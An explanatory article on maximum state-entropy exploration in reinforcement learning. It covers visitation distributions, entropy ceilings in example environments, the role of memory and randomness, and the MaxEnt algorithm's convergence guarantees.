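# Maximum state-entropy exploration: what it optimises, and whether the drive to cover states ever saturates

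## What does it mean to maximise the entropy of visited states?

Maximum state-entropy exploration is an objective in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts and observes what follows) learns from numerical rewards. It rewards the agent for spreading its visits as evenly as possible over the states it can reach, rather than for completing a task. A state is a description of the agent's situation, such as its square on a grid or the position and speed of every joint of a simulated robot. Training maximises the entropy of the visits, a measure from information theory of how evenly a distribution is spread.

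Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) gave the idea its present form in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*. They asked what an agent could hope to learn in an environment without rewards, and proposed that one natural answer is a policy whose distribution over states is as uniform as possible. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026) credit them as the first to reward agents for visiting different states, in *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*.

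### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each possible next state and depend only on the current state and action. An ordinary MDP also assigns a reward to each action in each state. In a three-state example from *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one action leads to a particular state with probability 0.7 and has a reward of 5, while another action, taken in a different state, leads to that same state with probability 0.3 and has a reward of −1. Removing the rewards leaves a reward-free MDP, which is still enough to describe how an agent moves between states.

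A policy is the agent's rule for acting. In the simplest case, it assigns a probability to every action in every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. It usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) points out that discounting gives the agent a time horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps in this case.

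An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own experience rather than set by a task. One example is a bonus for entering a state the agent has seldom visited. Bolland and colleagues divide these bonuses into those that favour actions that reduce uncertainty about the environment and those that favour variety in states and actions. State entropy belongs to the second group.

### Three ways of counting visits

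A policy's state-visitation distribution, d, gives the share of time the policy spends in each state. Researchers use three versions, which differ in how they measure that time.

The discounted version, the one in Hazan and colleagues, gives early steps more weight than late ones:

d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s at step t), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. At γ = 0.9 the starting moment has a weight of 0.1, the next step 0.09, and the one after 0.081. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent experiment, in which the policy runs for a random number of steps drawn from a geometric distribution and then stops. The probability that it stops in s is d(s). At γ = 0.9 the average run lasts nine steps.

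*Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) uses episodes of a fixed length T and defines d(s) as the expected fraction of those T steps that the agent spends in state s. As T grows without limit, this fraction approaches the policy's steady-state distribution. A unique steady state exists when the policy's movements are ergodic, which means roughly that the agent keeps returning to every state and the influence of its starting point fades.

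The same behaviour can produce quite different distributions under the three definitions. Suppose an agent starts in state A, moves to state B on its first step and stays there forever. A makes up 10 percent of the discounted distribution with γ = 0.9, 25 percent of the distribution over an episode of four time steps (counting the start), and none of the long-run distribution. Researchers disagree about which to use. Adamczyk and colleagues favour the long-run version because an exploring agent ought to visit states beyond any artificial time horizon, whereas Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, call infinite horizons impractical and choose a finite one.

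In all three, d is an average over possible runs. If an agent tosses a coin to choose the left or right room and then stays there, d splits evenly between the rooms even though no single run visits both. d also describes a policy's behaviour, not the states visited while training it. Pratticò and colleagues warn that a method may discover many states during training and still produce a policy that keeps to a small region.

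### Entropy, and why log N bounds it

The entropy of a state-visitation distribution is

H(d) = − Σ d(s) · log d(s),

where the sum runs over all states and a state with no visits contributes zero. The quantity −log d(s) is large for rarely visited states and small for common ones, so entropy is the average rarity, on a logarithmic scale, of the state in which one would find the agent. An agent that never leaves one state has entropy zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

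Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, compares two distributions p and q over the same states:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) ).

KL(p ‖ q) is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. Some terms of the sum may be negative, but the total cannot be, because log x never exceeds x − 1. Setting x = q(s) / p(s), weighting by p(s) and summing gives −KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log( q(s) / p(s) ) ≤ Σ q(s) − Σ p(s) ≤ 0. The divergence behaves a little like a distance, although swapping p and q generally changes its value.

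Now let q be the uniform distribution u, which gives each of N states a share of 1/N. Then

KL(d ‖ u) = Σ d(s) · log( N · d(s) ) = log N · Σ d(s) + Σ d(s) · log d(s) = log N − H(d),

because the shares d(s) sum to one. Rearranged, H(d) = log N − KL(d ‖ u). Maximising entropy over a fixed set of states is therefore the same problem as minimising the divergence from perfectly even visits. And since the divergence is never negative, entropy can never exceed log N, a value it attains only when all N shares are equal. Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, use the identity for the opposite purpose, to keep a system's distribution concentrated and away from uniform.

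In an example with four states, one policy spends 70 percent of its time in the first state and 10 percent in each of the others, while a second policy divides its time equally among all four.

| Share of visits | Entropy (nats) | Divergence from uniform (nats) | Effective number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 10, 10, 10 percent | 0.940 | 0.446 | 2.56 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 percent | 1.386 | 0 | 4 |

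In both rows, the entropy and the divergence add up to log 4, or 1.386. The last column, e raised to the entropy, is more intuitive because it gives the number of equally visited states that would have the same entropy. The lopsided policy visits all four states, but its visits are only about as diverse as an even split over two and a half states.

The idea comes from ecology, where species take the place of states. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, shows why the conversion is useful with the example of a plague that wipes out 90 percent of a continent's million equally common species. Entropy falls by only about 17 percent, because it is a logarithm. The effective number falls by 90 percent, from a million to a hundred thousand, as a reader would expect of a measure of diversity. Similarly, a small change in the entropy of an agent's visited states can correspond to a very large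 change in the number of states it covers.

Log N is an upper limit, and the environment may not allow any policy to reach it. The entropy ceiling of an environment is the largest state entropy that any policy can attain there. In the four-state example with a fixed starting state and a discount factor of 0.5, the first time step carries half the total weight, so every policy gives the starting state a share of at least 50 percent. The best conceivable split is one half for the starting state and one sixth for each of the others, which gives 1.242 nats, or 3.46 effective states. For continuous states, an integral replaces the sum, and in a space of finite volume the upper limit is the logarithm of that volume instead of log N.

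### From a score to a reward

Entropy is measured over all of a policy's visits, but a reinforcement learner needs a reward at each step. Adamczyk and colleagues, who apply the idea to pairs of states and actions, derive one from the definition of entropy. They set the intrinsic reward to −log d, so that a policy's long-run average reward equals the entropy of its visits. Under the lopsided policy above, a visit to the crowded first state earns 0.357 and a visit to any of the other three earns 2.303. The average, weighted by how often the agent visits each state, is 0.940. If the agent visited all four states equally often, each visit would earn 1.386.

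These rewards change whenever the agent's behaviour changes, because d depends on the policy. Lee and colleagues note that maximising them is therefore not an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the rewards stay fixed while the policy improves. The objective also differs from rewarding random actions, which is usually called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Bolland and colleagues describe that practice as neglecting the policy's influence on which states the agent visits.

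### Preparing for tasks not yet known

The main reason to visit states evenly is that the agent doesn't yet know what task it will face. In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) describe an agent that trains for a long period without rewards from the environment, then faces a short test with rewards. Lee and colleagues present the benefit as reuse of a single exploration policy, which is learned once and can serve many later tasks, whereas methods that explore for one task must start again for the next.

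This helps most when rewards are sparse, meaning the agent receives no useful signal until it reaches its goal. An agent that begins such a task by moving around near its starting point may never receive a reward to learn from. To avoid this, some approaches store the experience from the first phase and later work out which moments a new task would have rewarded. Pratticò and colleagues object that this is often impossible, because there may be no meaningful feedback until the agent reaches the goal. In that case, the agent carries over its behaviour to the new task rather than its stored experience.

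One reason to want even visits is that the later task may be unknown. Suppose it will reward the agent for being in one of the four states, and nobody knows which. The policy with the 70-10-10-10 split does well if the goal is the first state, but in the worst case it is in the right state only 10 percent of the time. The even policy is in the right state 25 percent of the time wherever the goal is, and no other split can guarantee as much, because the shares must add up to one. Mutti and colleagues appeal to a general result of this kind: for an unknown goal-reaching task, a uniform distribution over states minimises the worst-case regret, meaning the largest shortfall against an agent that knew the goal beforehand. They also compare the first phase to infancy, when a child explores its surroundings almost exhaustively without knowing much about the tasks ahead. The regret argument is the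 stronger of the two, but it doesn't apply if the designer already knows that most future tasks lie in one corner of the space.

State entropy is one way to make "good exploration" precise. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) sets it beside another, in which the agent learns to travel to any reachable goal on request and the theory prescribes no particular distribution of visits. A more basic doubt is whether visiting states evenly teaches an agent anything. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) separates even coverage from learning in a three-state environment. From the starting state, the action TEST leads to one of two final states, depending on a hidden fact about the environment. The other action, RANDOM, picks a final state by a fair coin toss. After either action, the agent stays in the final state forever.

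Only TEST reveals the hidden fact, but RANDOM spreads the expected visits over both final states. With γ = 0.9, RANDOM scores 0.949 nats against 0.325 for TEST, and Viteri and colleagues prove that every entropy-maximising policy chooses RANDOM, whatever the discount factor. Such an agent can do no better than guess at the hidden fact. The proof concerns a single run with no restarts, so an agent that restarts many times during training might still learn the answer. It does show that the objective rewards covering states, which is different from gaining knowledge.

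This leaves open how long the objective keeps rewarding the agent. The coverage drive is the tendency the objective produces to visit more states or to visit them more evenly. In a fixed set of four states, the score cannot exceed 1.386 nats, but a fifth state would raise the limit to 1.609. Once coverage is even, does the drive end, persist or shift towards finding new states? The answer may depend on whether "end" refers to the score, the reward signal or the agent's behaviour.

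## What does the best policy look like?

In most environments, the policy with the highest state entropy does not visit every state equally often, because walls, one-way doors and bottlenecks restrict how an agent can divide its time. The best policy therefore depends on which visitation distributions the agent can produce, and the entropy ceiling is the highest entropy among them.

### The set of achievable distributions

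An agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived there. To express this, let d(s, a) be the share of time a policy spends in state s taking action a, so that d(s) is the sum of d(s, a) over all actions. For discounted visits, Hazan and colleagues write the requirement as one equation per state:

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · d₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · d(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. Here d₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The left side is the share of time in s, and the right side adds the weight of the starting moment to the discounted flow into s. These equations are known as flow constraints. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, also give the long-run version, which has no starting term and no discount. In the long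 run, the share of time in each state simply equals the flow into it.

The constraints are linear, so if two distributions satisfy them, every weighted average of the two does as well. The achievable distributions therefore form a convex set, which is a polytope (a solid with flat faces) when there are finitely many states and actions. Every distribution in the set is produced by some policy, namely the one that takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) / d(s).

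Entropy is concave on this set, which means that the entropy of an average of two distributions is at least the average of their entropies. Because the set is convex, any local maximum is also the global maximum. Entropy is also strictly concave, so exactly one state-visitation distribution maximises it, although several policies may produce that distribution. If the designer knows all the transition probabilities, finding this distribution is a standard convex optimisation problem.

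State entropy is not concave in the policy's action probabilities. Hazan and colleagues prove this with an environment that has six states and two actions. From the start state, the agent goes left or right to one of two middle states, then left or right again to one of three end states. The central end state can be reached from both middle states. Policy A first goes left with probability 2/3. From the left middle state it then goes left half the time, and from the right middle state it always goes right. Policy B is its mirror image. Each policy reaches each end state with probability 1/3, which gives an entropy of 1.099 nats. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that reaches the end states with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and the entropy falls to 1.082 nats.

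Averaging the action probabilities of two policies, A and B, generally doesn't average their visitation distributions, because the probability of a path is a product of action probabilities, and an average of products generally differs from the product of the averages. A mixture policy avoids this problem by drawing one of several policies at the start of an episode and following it to the end. Choosing between A and B with equal probability therefore produces exactly the average of their visitation distributions.

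### A hub and its leaves

A simple environment shows how far the flow constraints can lower the maximum entropy below log N. The agent can move from a central hub to any of n leaves, and from each leaf it can only move back to the hub. Because it alternates between the hub and a leaf, in the long run it spends half its time in the hub and half in the leaves under any policy.

The policy controls only how the agent divides its leaf visits. If a fraction qᵢ of them go to leaf i, that leaf has a share of qᵢ/2, and

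H(d) = ½ · log 2 + Σ (qᵢ/2) · log(2/qᵢ) = log 2 + ½ · H(q).

H(q) is at most log n, which the agent reaches by choosing all leaves equally often. The maximum state entropy is therefore log 2 + ½ log n, and the effective number of states is 2√n.

| Leaves | States | log N (nats) | Entropy ceiling (nats) | Effective number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.609 | 1.386 | 4 |
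| 100 | 101 | 4.615 | 2.996 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 9.210 | 5.298 | 200 |

With 100 leaves, the best possible policy reaches an effective number of 20 states out of 101. It visits every state, but spends half its time at the hub and only half a percent at each leaf. An observer who compared its entropy with log N would wrongly think that the agent had a lot left to learn.

Allowing the agent to wait in a leaf can remove the gap. If it chooses among the leaves evenly and exits each one with probability 1/n per step, it spends an average of n steps in a leaf for each step in the hub, so all n + 1 states get equal shares. With 100 leaves, the effective number of states rises from 20 to 101, although no states have been added. Coverage also depends on what counts as a visit, and Adamczyk and colleagues maximise the entropy of state-action pairs. If the original four-leaf hub offers four actions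 in the hub and one in each leaf, choosing evenly covers all eight pairs equally, with a share of one eighth each.

### Why the policy needs no memory but usually needs chance

A policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, but a stationary policy is much simpler because its action probabilities depend only on the current state. Hazan and colleagues show that, for discounted visits, considering only stationary policies does not lower the maximum entropy. For any policy with visitation distribution d(s, a), the stationary policy that chooses action a in state s with probability d(s, a) / d(s) has the same visitation distribution and so the same entropy.

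The four-leaf hub illustrates the conversion for long-run visits. One mixture policy picks a leaf at random at the start and then shuttles between the hub and that leaf forever. Averaged over runs, the hub gets half of the visits and each leaf gets an eighth. The matching stationary policy picks a leaf at random each time it is in the hub, which gives the same shares and therefore the same score, although each run of the mixture policy visits only two states.

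The result needs qualifying outside the discounted case. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) also cover fixed-length episodes and long-run visits in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, but they allow the action probabilities to change with the time step. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) note in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that a stationary policy may not be enough for long-run visits in some environments where the agent can end up in separate regions.

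A two-state example shows why. The agent starts in A, where it can stay or move to B, and it can never leave B. A stationary policy with any chance of moving eventually moves and spends all its time in B in the long run, while one that never moves spends all its time in A, so both have zero entropy. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin on the first step to decide whether to move, and then stays put, its expected share of time in each state is one half and the entropy is log 2. With discounting, a stationary policy can also achieve this even split, for example by moving with probability 1/9 on each step in A when γ = 0.9.

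Randomness is harder to do without than memory. A deterministic stationary policy on the hub always goes to the same leaf, so its effective number of states is two however many leaves there are. *SEMDICE* (2025) gives a three-state example in which a policy that always takes one action in a certain state never visits a second state, while a policy that always takes the other action never returns to the third.

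Ordinary reinforcement learning does not require randomness. With a fixed reward, a policy's score is a linear function of its visitation distribution. A linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at a corner, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. Entropy is curved, so it can peak in the middle of a face. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that in general no fixed reward has exactly the entropy-maximising policies as its optimal policies, because every fixed reward has an optimal deterministic policy.

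### A test for the optimum

Although a fixed reward cannot single out the best policy, it can check whether a given policy is the best. Let d\* be the achievable distribution with the highest entropy and d′ any other achievable distribution. Since the set is convex, moving a small fraction ε of the way from d\* towards d′ gives another achievable distribution. Entropy cannot rise along the way, so its slope at ε = 0 must be zero or negative. That slope is

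Σ (d′(s) − d\*(s)) · (−log d\*(s) − 1) = Σ d′(s) · (−log d\*(s)) − H(d\*).

The −1 drops out because the shares in d′ and d\* both sum to one. It follows that, for every achievable d′,

Σ d′(s) · (−log d\*(s)) ≤ H(d\*).

The left side is the average reward of the policy with state distribution d′ when each visit to state s earns −log d\*(s). So if we fix the rewards using the best policy's state distribution, no policy can earn more than H(d\*) on average, and the best policy earns exactly that.

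The condition is also sufficient. KL(d′ ‖ d\*) is never negative, so H(d′) is at most Σ d′(s) · (−log d\*(s)). If that sum is at most H(d\*) for every policy, no policy has higher entropy than d\*. The best policy also gives a positive share to every state that can have one under some policy, because a state with zero share would carry an infinite reward and violate the inequality.

On the four-leaf hub, the best distribution gives the hub a share of 1/2 and each leaf 1/8. With rewards frozen at that distribution, a visit to the hub earns log 2, or 0.69, and a visit to a leaf earns log 8, or 2.08. Every policy alternates between the hub and some leaf, so every policy earns an average of 1.39 per step, which is the entropy ceiling. This confirms that the distribution is optimal, but the rewards don't identify a policy that produces it. An agent that always picks the first leaf earns as much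 as one that picks at random, even though the entropy of its state distribution is only 0.69.

The test can also show that a policy is not optimal. Suppose the agent divides its leaf visits 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent. The policy's entropy is 1.163, and a visit to one of the neglected leaves earns 3.00. A policy that always went to such a leaf would average 1.84, which is more than 1.163, so the current policy is not optimal. The same calculation bounds the possible improvement, because the maximum entropy can't exceed the highest average that any policy could earn under the frozen rewards. Here the maximum entropy lies between 1.163 and 1.84.

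The condition can also be read as a Nash equilibrium of a mean-field game, a game with a very large number of agents, each of which earns more in a less crowded state. At the optimum, no single agent can gain by changing its route while the others keep to theirs. *Reimagining Demand-Side Management with Mean Field Learning* (2023) proves that equilibrium and optimality coincide for a class of convex control problems, and *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) relies on a general result that every problem with a concave objective of this sort is equivalent to such a game. Rewards are still positive at the equilibrium, even though changing course brings no gain. On the hub, the agent earns 1.39 per step indefinitely.

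### How far ahead the objective counts

The ceiling also depends on how the objective counts time. If the agent starts in the hub, the discounted flow constraint gives the hub a share of 1/(1 + γ), which is always more than one half. The four-leaf hub then has these ceilings:

| Visits counted | Share of the hub | Entropy ceiling (nats) | Effective number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | 66.7 percent | 1.099 | 3.00 |
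| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 52.6 percent | 1.348 | 3.85 |
| Episode of five time steps | 60.0 percent | 1.228 | 3.41 |
| Long run | 50.0 percent | 1.386 | 4.00 |

In all four cases, the best policy is to pick leaves at random, and the differences come entirely from the weight of the starting state. In a larger environment, the choice of horizon also changes the best behaviour. An agent cannot reach a state k steps from the start before step k, so under discounting, all states at least k steps away together receive at most γᵏ of the total weight. At γ = 0.99, states 500 or more steps away together receive at most 0.7 percent.

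Adamczyk and colleagues object to discounting for this reason. An agent that maximises discounted entropy evens out its discounted visits, but the designer may care about where it spends its time in the long run. Their own method weights all time steps equally. It assumes that movement is deterministic, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that its returns to a state don't follow a fixed cycle. The last condition excludes even the simple hub, where the agent is back at the centre on every second step. Bolland and colleagues instead call the discounted distribution the more desirable one to learn, although they acknowledge that the exponentially fading influence of later steps can make learning it difficult.

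The argument for optimising the long-run distribution is convincing when the agent is never reset and can return to every state. It is much weaker when some moves are irreversible, because the long-run distribution gives no weight to anything the agent does before it enters a region it can't leave. A policy that visits a hundred rooms before falling into a pit scores the same as one that falls in straight away. If the agent will be reset after T steps anyway, an episode of T steps is the natural unit to optimise over.

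A policy can score highly under any of these horizons and still be slow to cover the states. In the 100-leaf hub with waiting, the stationary policy that visits all states equally often in the long run stays in each leaf for 100 steps on average and needs about 52,000 steps to visit every leaf. A policy that picks leaves at random and never waits needs only about 1,040 steps, even though its effective number of states is only 20.

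### Even on average, uneven in every run

The objective measures the entropy of average visits, and an average over many runs can look very different from any one of them. The choice between RANDOM and TEST in the three-state environment of Viteri and colleagues, which leaves the agent in one of two end states for good, is an extreme case. If the agent chooses TEST with probability p, its entropy is

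H = h(γ) + γ · h((1 + p)/2),

where h(u) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities u and 1 − u. The last term is largest at p = 0, which is why every optimal policy picks RANDOM.

At γ = 0.9 the maximum entropy is 0.949 nats. Any single run spends a share of 0.1 in the start state and 0.9 in one end state, so its entropy is only 0.325 nats. The remaining 0.624 nats come from differences between runs. TEST also gives 0.325 nats in every run. Scoring single runs would therefore remove the preference for RANDOM, but the agent would then be indifferent between the two actions and have no reason to find out the hidden fact.

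Mutti and colleagues study an objective that computes the entropy of the state visits in each run and then averages over runs. The usual objective averages the visits first and then computes the entropy. Because entropy is concave, the first score can never exceed the second. In their example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. The best policy without memory chooses a room at random each time the agent is in the middle. Visits are even on average, but in half of all runs the agent explores the same room twice. An agent with memory could go to the room it had not yet explored.

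The four-leaf hub shows the size of the loss. The agent makes four leaf visits in an episode of eight time steps. If it remembers where it has been, it can visit each leaf once, for an entropy of 1.386 in every episode. If it picks a leaf at random each time, it sees all four in only 9 percent of episodes, and its average single-run entropy is 1.152. A clock would work as well as memory here, since the agent could assign a different leaf to each visit in advance. Such a plan no longer works when the agent's movements are partly random and it can't predict where it will have been.

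A policy with memory also doesn't need to randomise. Mutti and colleagues prove that, for single runs, some deterministic policy with access to the full history is always optimal. They treat each possible history as a state and give the run's entropy as a reward at the end. This turns the task into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which has a deterministic solution. The best memoryless policy sometimes has to randomise because it lacks this history, and they show that wherever it does, it performs strictly worse than the best policy with memory.

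The drawback is that the best policy with memory is hard to compute. With S states and T steps there can be as many as Sᵀ histories, or more than a billion for eight states and ten steps. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding this policy is NP-hard, by showing that a method for it would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. But the usual objective is a convex problem when the transitions are known, which helps explain why most methods optimise it even when the designer wants coverage within a run.

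Their experiments are small enough to solve exactly. In a three-state version of the two rooms, with episodes of nine steps, the policy with memory always follows an ideal path, while the memoryless one often repeats a side. In River Swim, a chain of three states whose far end is hard to reach, both policies get there equally well in ten steps, but only the one with memory then balances its visits to the earlier states. How much memory an agent needs depends on the environment. Knowing the previous state is enough in the two-room problem, but in River Swim using anything less than the full history lowers entropy somewhat. These results illustrate the theorems but are weak evidence of how much memory would help in a large environment.

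Longer runs can close the gap. A stationary policy that picks leaves at random on the hub will, over a long enough run, divide its time almost exactly as the average predicts. In the environment of Viteri and colleagues, the gap never closes because a run cannot undo its first outcome. Santos and colleagues show that even endless runs don't close the gap under discounting, since early steps keep their weight however long the run continues. They prove that pooling K runs before computing the score leaves an expected shortfall of at least a constant divided by K. The constant is larger when visits vary more from run to run.

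Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) show in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* that, over n episodes, the loss from optimising the usual objective instead of the pooled one is at most proportional to T · √(S/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. Their example of where this matters is a robot that trains in a simulator and then has a single attempt in the real world. The bound applies only to objectives whose slope is limited. Entropy must be smoothed to meet this condition, because its slope becomes infinite as a state's share of visits approaches zero.

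Bolland and colleagues propose a compromise that avoids a search over histories. At each step, their intrinsic reward is the entropy of the discounted distribution of the agent's future visits, given its current state and action. An agent in a corner gets little reward unless its future visits are varied, even if other runs cover the rest of the space. They prove that the average of this reward is a lower bound on the usual entropy, up to an error term. If the policy has a steady state, that term goes to zero as γ approaches one.

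Bolland and colleagues tested the idea in Minigrid, a collection of small grid mazes in which the agent can turn, move forward or stand still. They compared the new reward with the usual objective, both of which measured variety in the agent's position, and with a reward for random actions. When episodes began at random positions, average coverage was often similar for all three, because even random movement from scattered starting points covers the grid. In the harder mazes, the usual objective achieved the highest average coverage, the new reward came close behind, and random actions did poorly. The new reward most often gave the best coverage within episodes, although the usual objective matched it by the end of training in some mazes and occasionally moved slightly ahead. The agent also learned faster with the new reward, which Bolland and colleagues attribute to the method's ability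 to reuse old experience. When they added a task reward, none of the exploration methods produced a significant improvement at the most favourable settings.

The measure of coverage within episodes is looser than the one Mutti and colleagues use. It averages over all runs that begin in the same starting state, so with a single fixed starting state it is identical to the usual objective. The new reward has the same limitation. In the environment of Viteri and colleagues, an agent with this reward would still choose RANDOM, because RANDOM leads to two end states with equal probability, which gives a reward of log 2, while TEST leads to a single state, which gives a reward of 0.

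## How can an agent find that policy with a guarantee?

When the designer knows every transition probability, a standard convex solver can find the best distribution. An agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know these probabilities, and there may be too many states to write out the flow constraints. Hazan and colleagues' MaxEnt algorithm avoids both difficulties by turning the problem into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. They prove how many of these tasks are enough to bring the agent within a chosen distance of the maximum entropy.

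### The MaxEnt algorithm

MaxEnt builds a mixture policy one member at a time, using two subroutines. A planner takes a reward for each state and returns a policy whose score is close to the best possible. A density estimator takes a policy and returns an approximation of its state-visitation distribution. The mixture starts with a single arbitrary policy, and the algorithm then repeats four steps:

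1. Estimate the mixture's state-visitation distribution d.
2. Set the reward for each state to the slope of the entropy with respect to that state's share, which is −log d(s) − 1.
3. Call the planner to find a policy that does well with these rewards.
4. Add this policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and multiply the weights of the existing members by 1 − η.

The −1 makes no difference here, as in the test for the optimum. The rewards change between rounds but stay fixed while the planner runs, so any existing reinforcement learning method can serve as the planner.

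In the four-leaf hub, suppose the first policy divides its long-run leaf visits 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent. Leaving out the −1, the reward is 1.05 for a visit to the first leaf and 3.00 for a visit to any other leaf. The planner therefore returns a policy that always goes to one of the less-visited leaves, say the second. When this policy is added to the mixture with weight η = 0.2, the first leaf's share of leaf visits falls to 0.8 × 70 = 56 percent, the second's rises to 0.8 × 10 + 20 = 28 percent, and the other two fall to 8 percent each. Entropy rises from 1.163 to 1.236 nats.

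In the second round, the first leaf earns 1.27, the second 1.97, and the third and fourth 3.22. The planner chooses the third leaf, and entropy reaches 1.304. Two more rounds give the following:

| Round | Leaf chosen by the new policy | Division of leaf visits (percent) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 1.163 |
| 1 | second | 56, 28, 8, 8 | 1.236 |
| 2 | third | 44.8, 22.4, 26.4, 6.4 | 1.304 |
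| 3 | fourth | 35.8, 17.9, 21.1, 25.1 | 1.369 |
| 4 | second | 28.7, 34.3, 16.9, 20.1 | 1.367 |

The ceiling is 1.386. Entropy falls slightly in the fourth round because a weight of 0.2 is too large a correction so close to the optimum. A smaller weight would eventually bring the mixture closer to the ceiling but take more rounds. In their conference slides, Hazan and colleagues instead give all the policies equal weight, which makes the procedure a form of fictitious play, a method from game theory.

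After many rounds, the result is close to the earlier mixture of policies that each travel between the hub and one leaf, so most runs visit only two states. MaxEnt doesn't convert this mixture into a stationary policy, and has to store every policy in it.

### Why it converges

MaxEnt applies the Frank–Wolfe (or conditional gradient) method from 1956, which maximises a smooth concave function over a convex set. At each step, the method replaces the function with a linear approximation at the current point, finds the point in the set that maximises this approximation, and moves a small part of the way there. For state entropy, the set contains all achievable visitation distributions and the linear approximation is an average reward, so maximising it is a planning problem. The algorithm never has to describe the set explicitly, because every mixture it forms is already in it.

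The convergence proof follows the gap G between the highest achievable score and the mixture's current score. Concavity means that the linear approximation never lies below the function, so under the current rewards the best distribution earns at least G more than the mixture. The planner's policy earns at least as much as the best distribution, apart from a small tolerance. Moving a fraction η of the way towards it should therefore gain at least ηG. The function curves away from its approximation, but this loses at most η²β, where the smoothness constant β limits how quickly the slope can change. With exact subroutines, this gives

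Gₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − η) · Gₖ + η²β.

Applying the inequality K times leaves a gap of at most B·e^(−ηK) + ηβ, where B is a bound on the size of the objective and its slopes. The first term is what remains of the initial gap. The second comes from the overshooting seen in round 4 and doesn't shrink with more rounds. Errors in planning and density estimation add small terms. To come within ε of the best score, Hazan and colleagues set η to 0.1ε/β and run about (10β/ε) · log(10B/ε) rounds.

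The number of states doesn't appear in this formula. In the 2019 conference version, Hazan and colleagues also let the designer restrict the planner to a class of policies, such as those a particular neural network can represent. The guarantee then compares the mixture with the best policy in that class, and it still requires a planner that comes close to the best score for any reward.

### Where the number of states comes in

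The formula doesn't apply to entropy directly, because the slope of entropy has no limit. If the hub agent had started by always going to the first leaf, the other three would have carried infinite rewards. Hazan and colleagues therefore optimise a smoothed version,

H_σ(d) = − Σ d(s) · log( d(s) + σ ),

where σ is a small positive number that keeps the rewards finite. The smoothed version differs from the true entropy by at most Nσ for N states, and its smoothness constant is 2/σ. Keeping the difference below ε requires a σ proportional to ε/N, which makes β proportional to N/ε. The guarantee for true entropy then requires

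(400 · N / ε²) · log( 10 · log N / ε )

rounds. For the hub's five states and ε = 0.1, that is about a million rounds, whereas the calculation by hand came within 0.1 of the ceiling after two. The formula covers the worst case, and it can be a very poor forecast of how long training will take.

If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it must also use episodes to learn them. The planner treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there m times. It builds a model from the known states, assigns the maximum reward to every other state, and finds a good policy for that model. When the agent follows this policy, either the policy is nearly optimal in the real environment or the agent soon reaches an unknown state, where it takes the action it has tried least often. With A actions, the second outcome can happen at most m · N · A times. The counts carry over from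 one round to the next, so the agent doesn't have to relearn the environment whenever the rewards change. This bonus for unknown states is separate from the entropy reward, and it disappears once every reachable state is known.

The density estimator runs the mixture many times and counts visits. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the whole procedure needs

N²A / (ε³(1 − γ)²) + N³ / ε⁶

episodes. The first term is the cost of planning. The second is the cost of counting visits, with about N/ε² rounds and N²/ε⁴ episodes per estimate. Halving ε multiplies the second term by 64, and doubling the number of states multiplies it by eight. The preprint and the conference version give the same rates.

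### Experiments on simulated robots

Hazan and colleagues tested MaxEnt on three standard simulations. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and in Pendulum, a motor swings a pole. Both have two-dimensional states, which they divided into grids of 10 by 9 and 8 by 8 cells, respectively. Ant is a four-legged robot with a 29-dimensional state. The conference version replaced MountainCar with Humanoid, a human body with a 376-dimensional state, and used a smooth density estimate for it instead of a grid.

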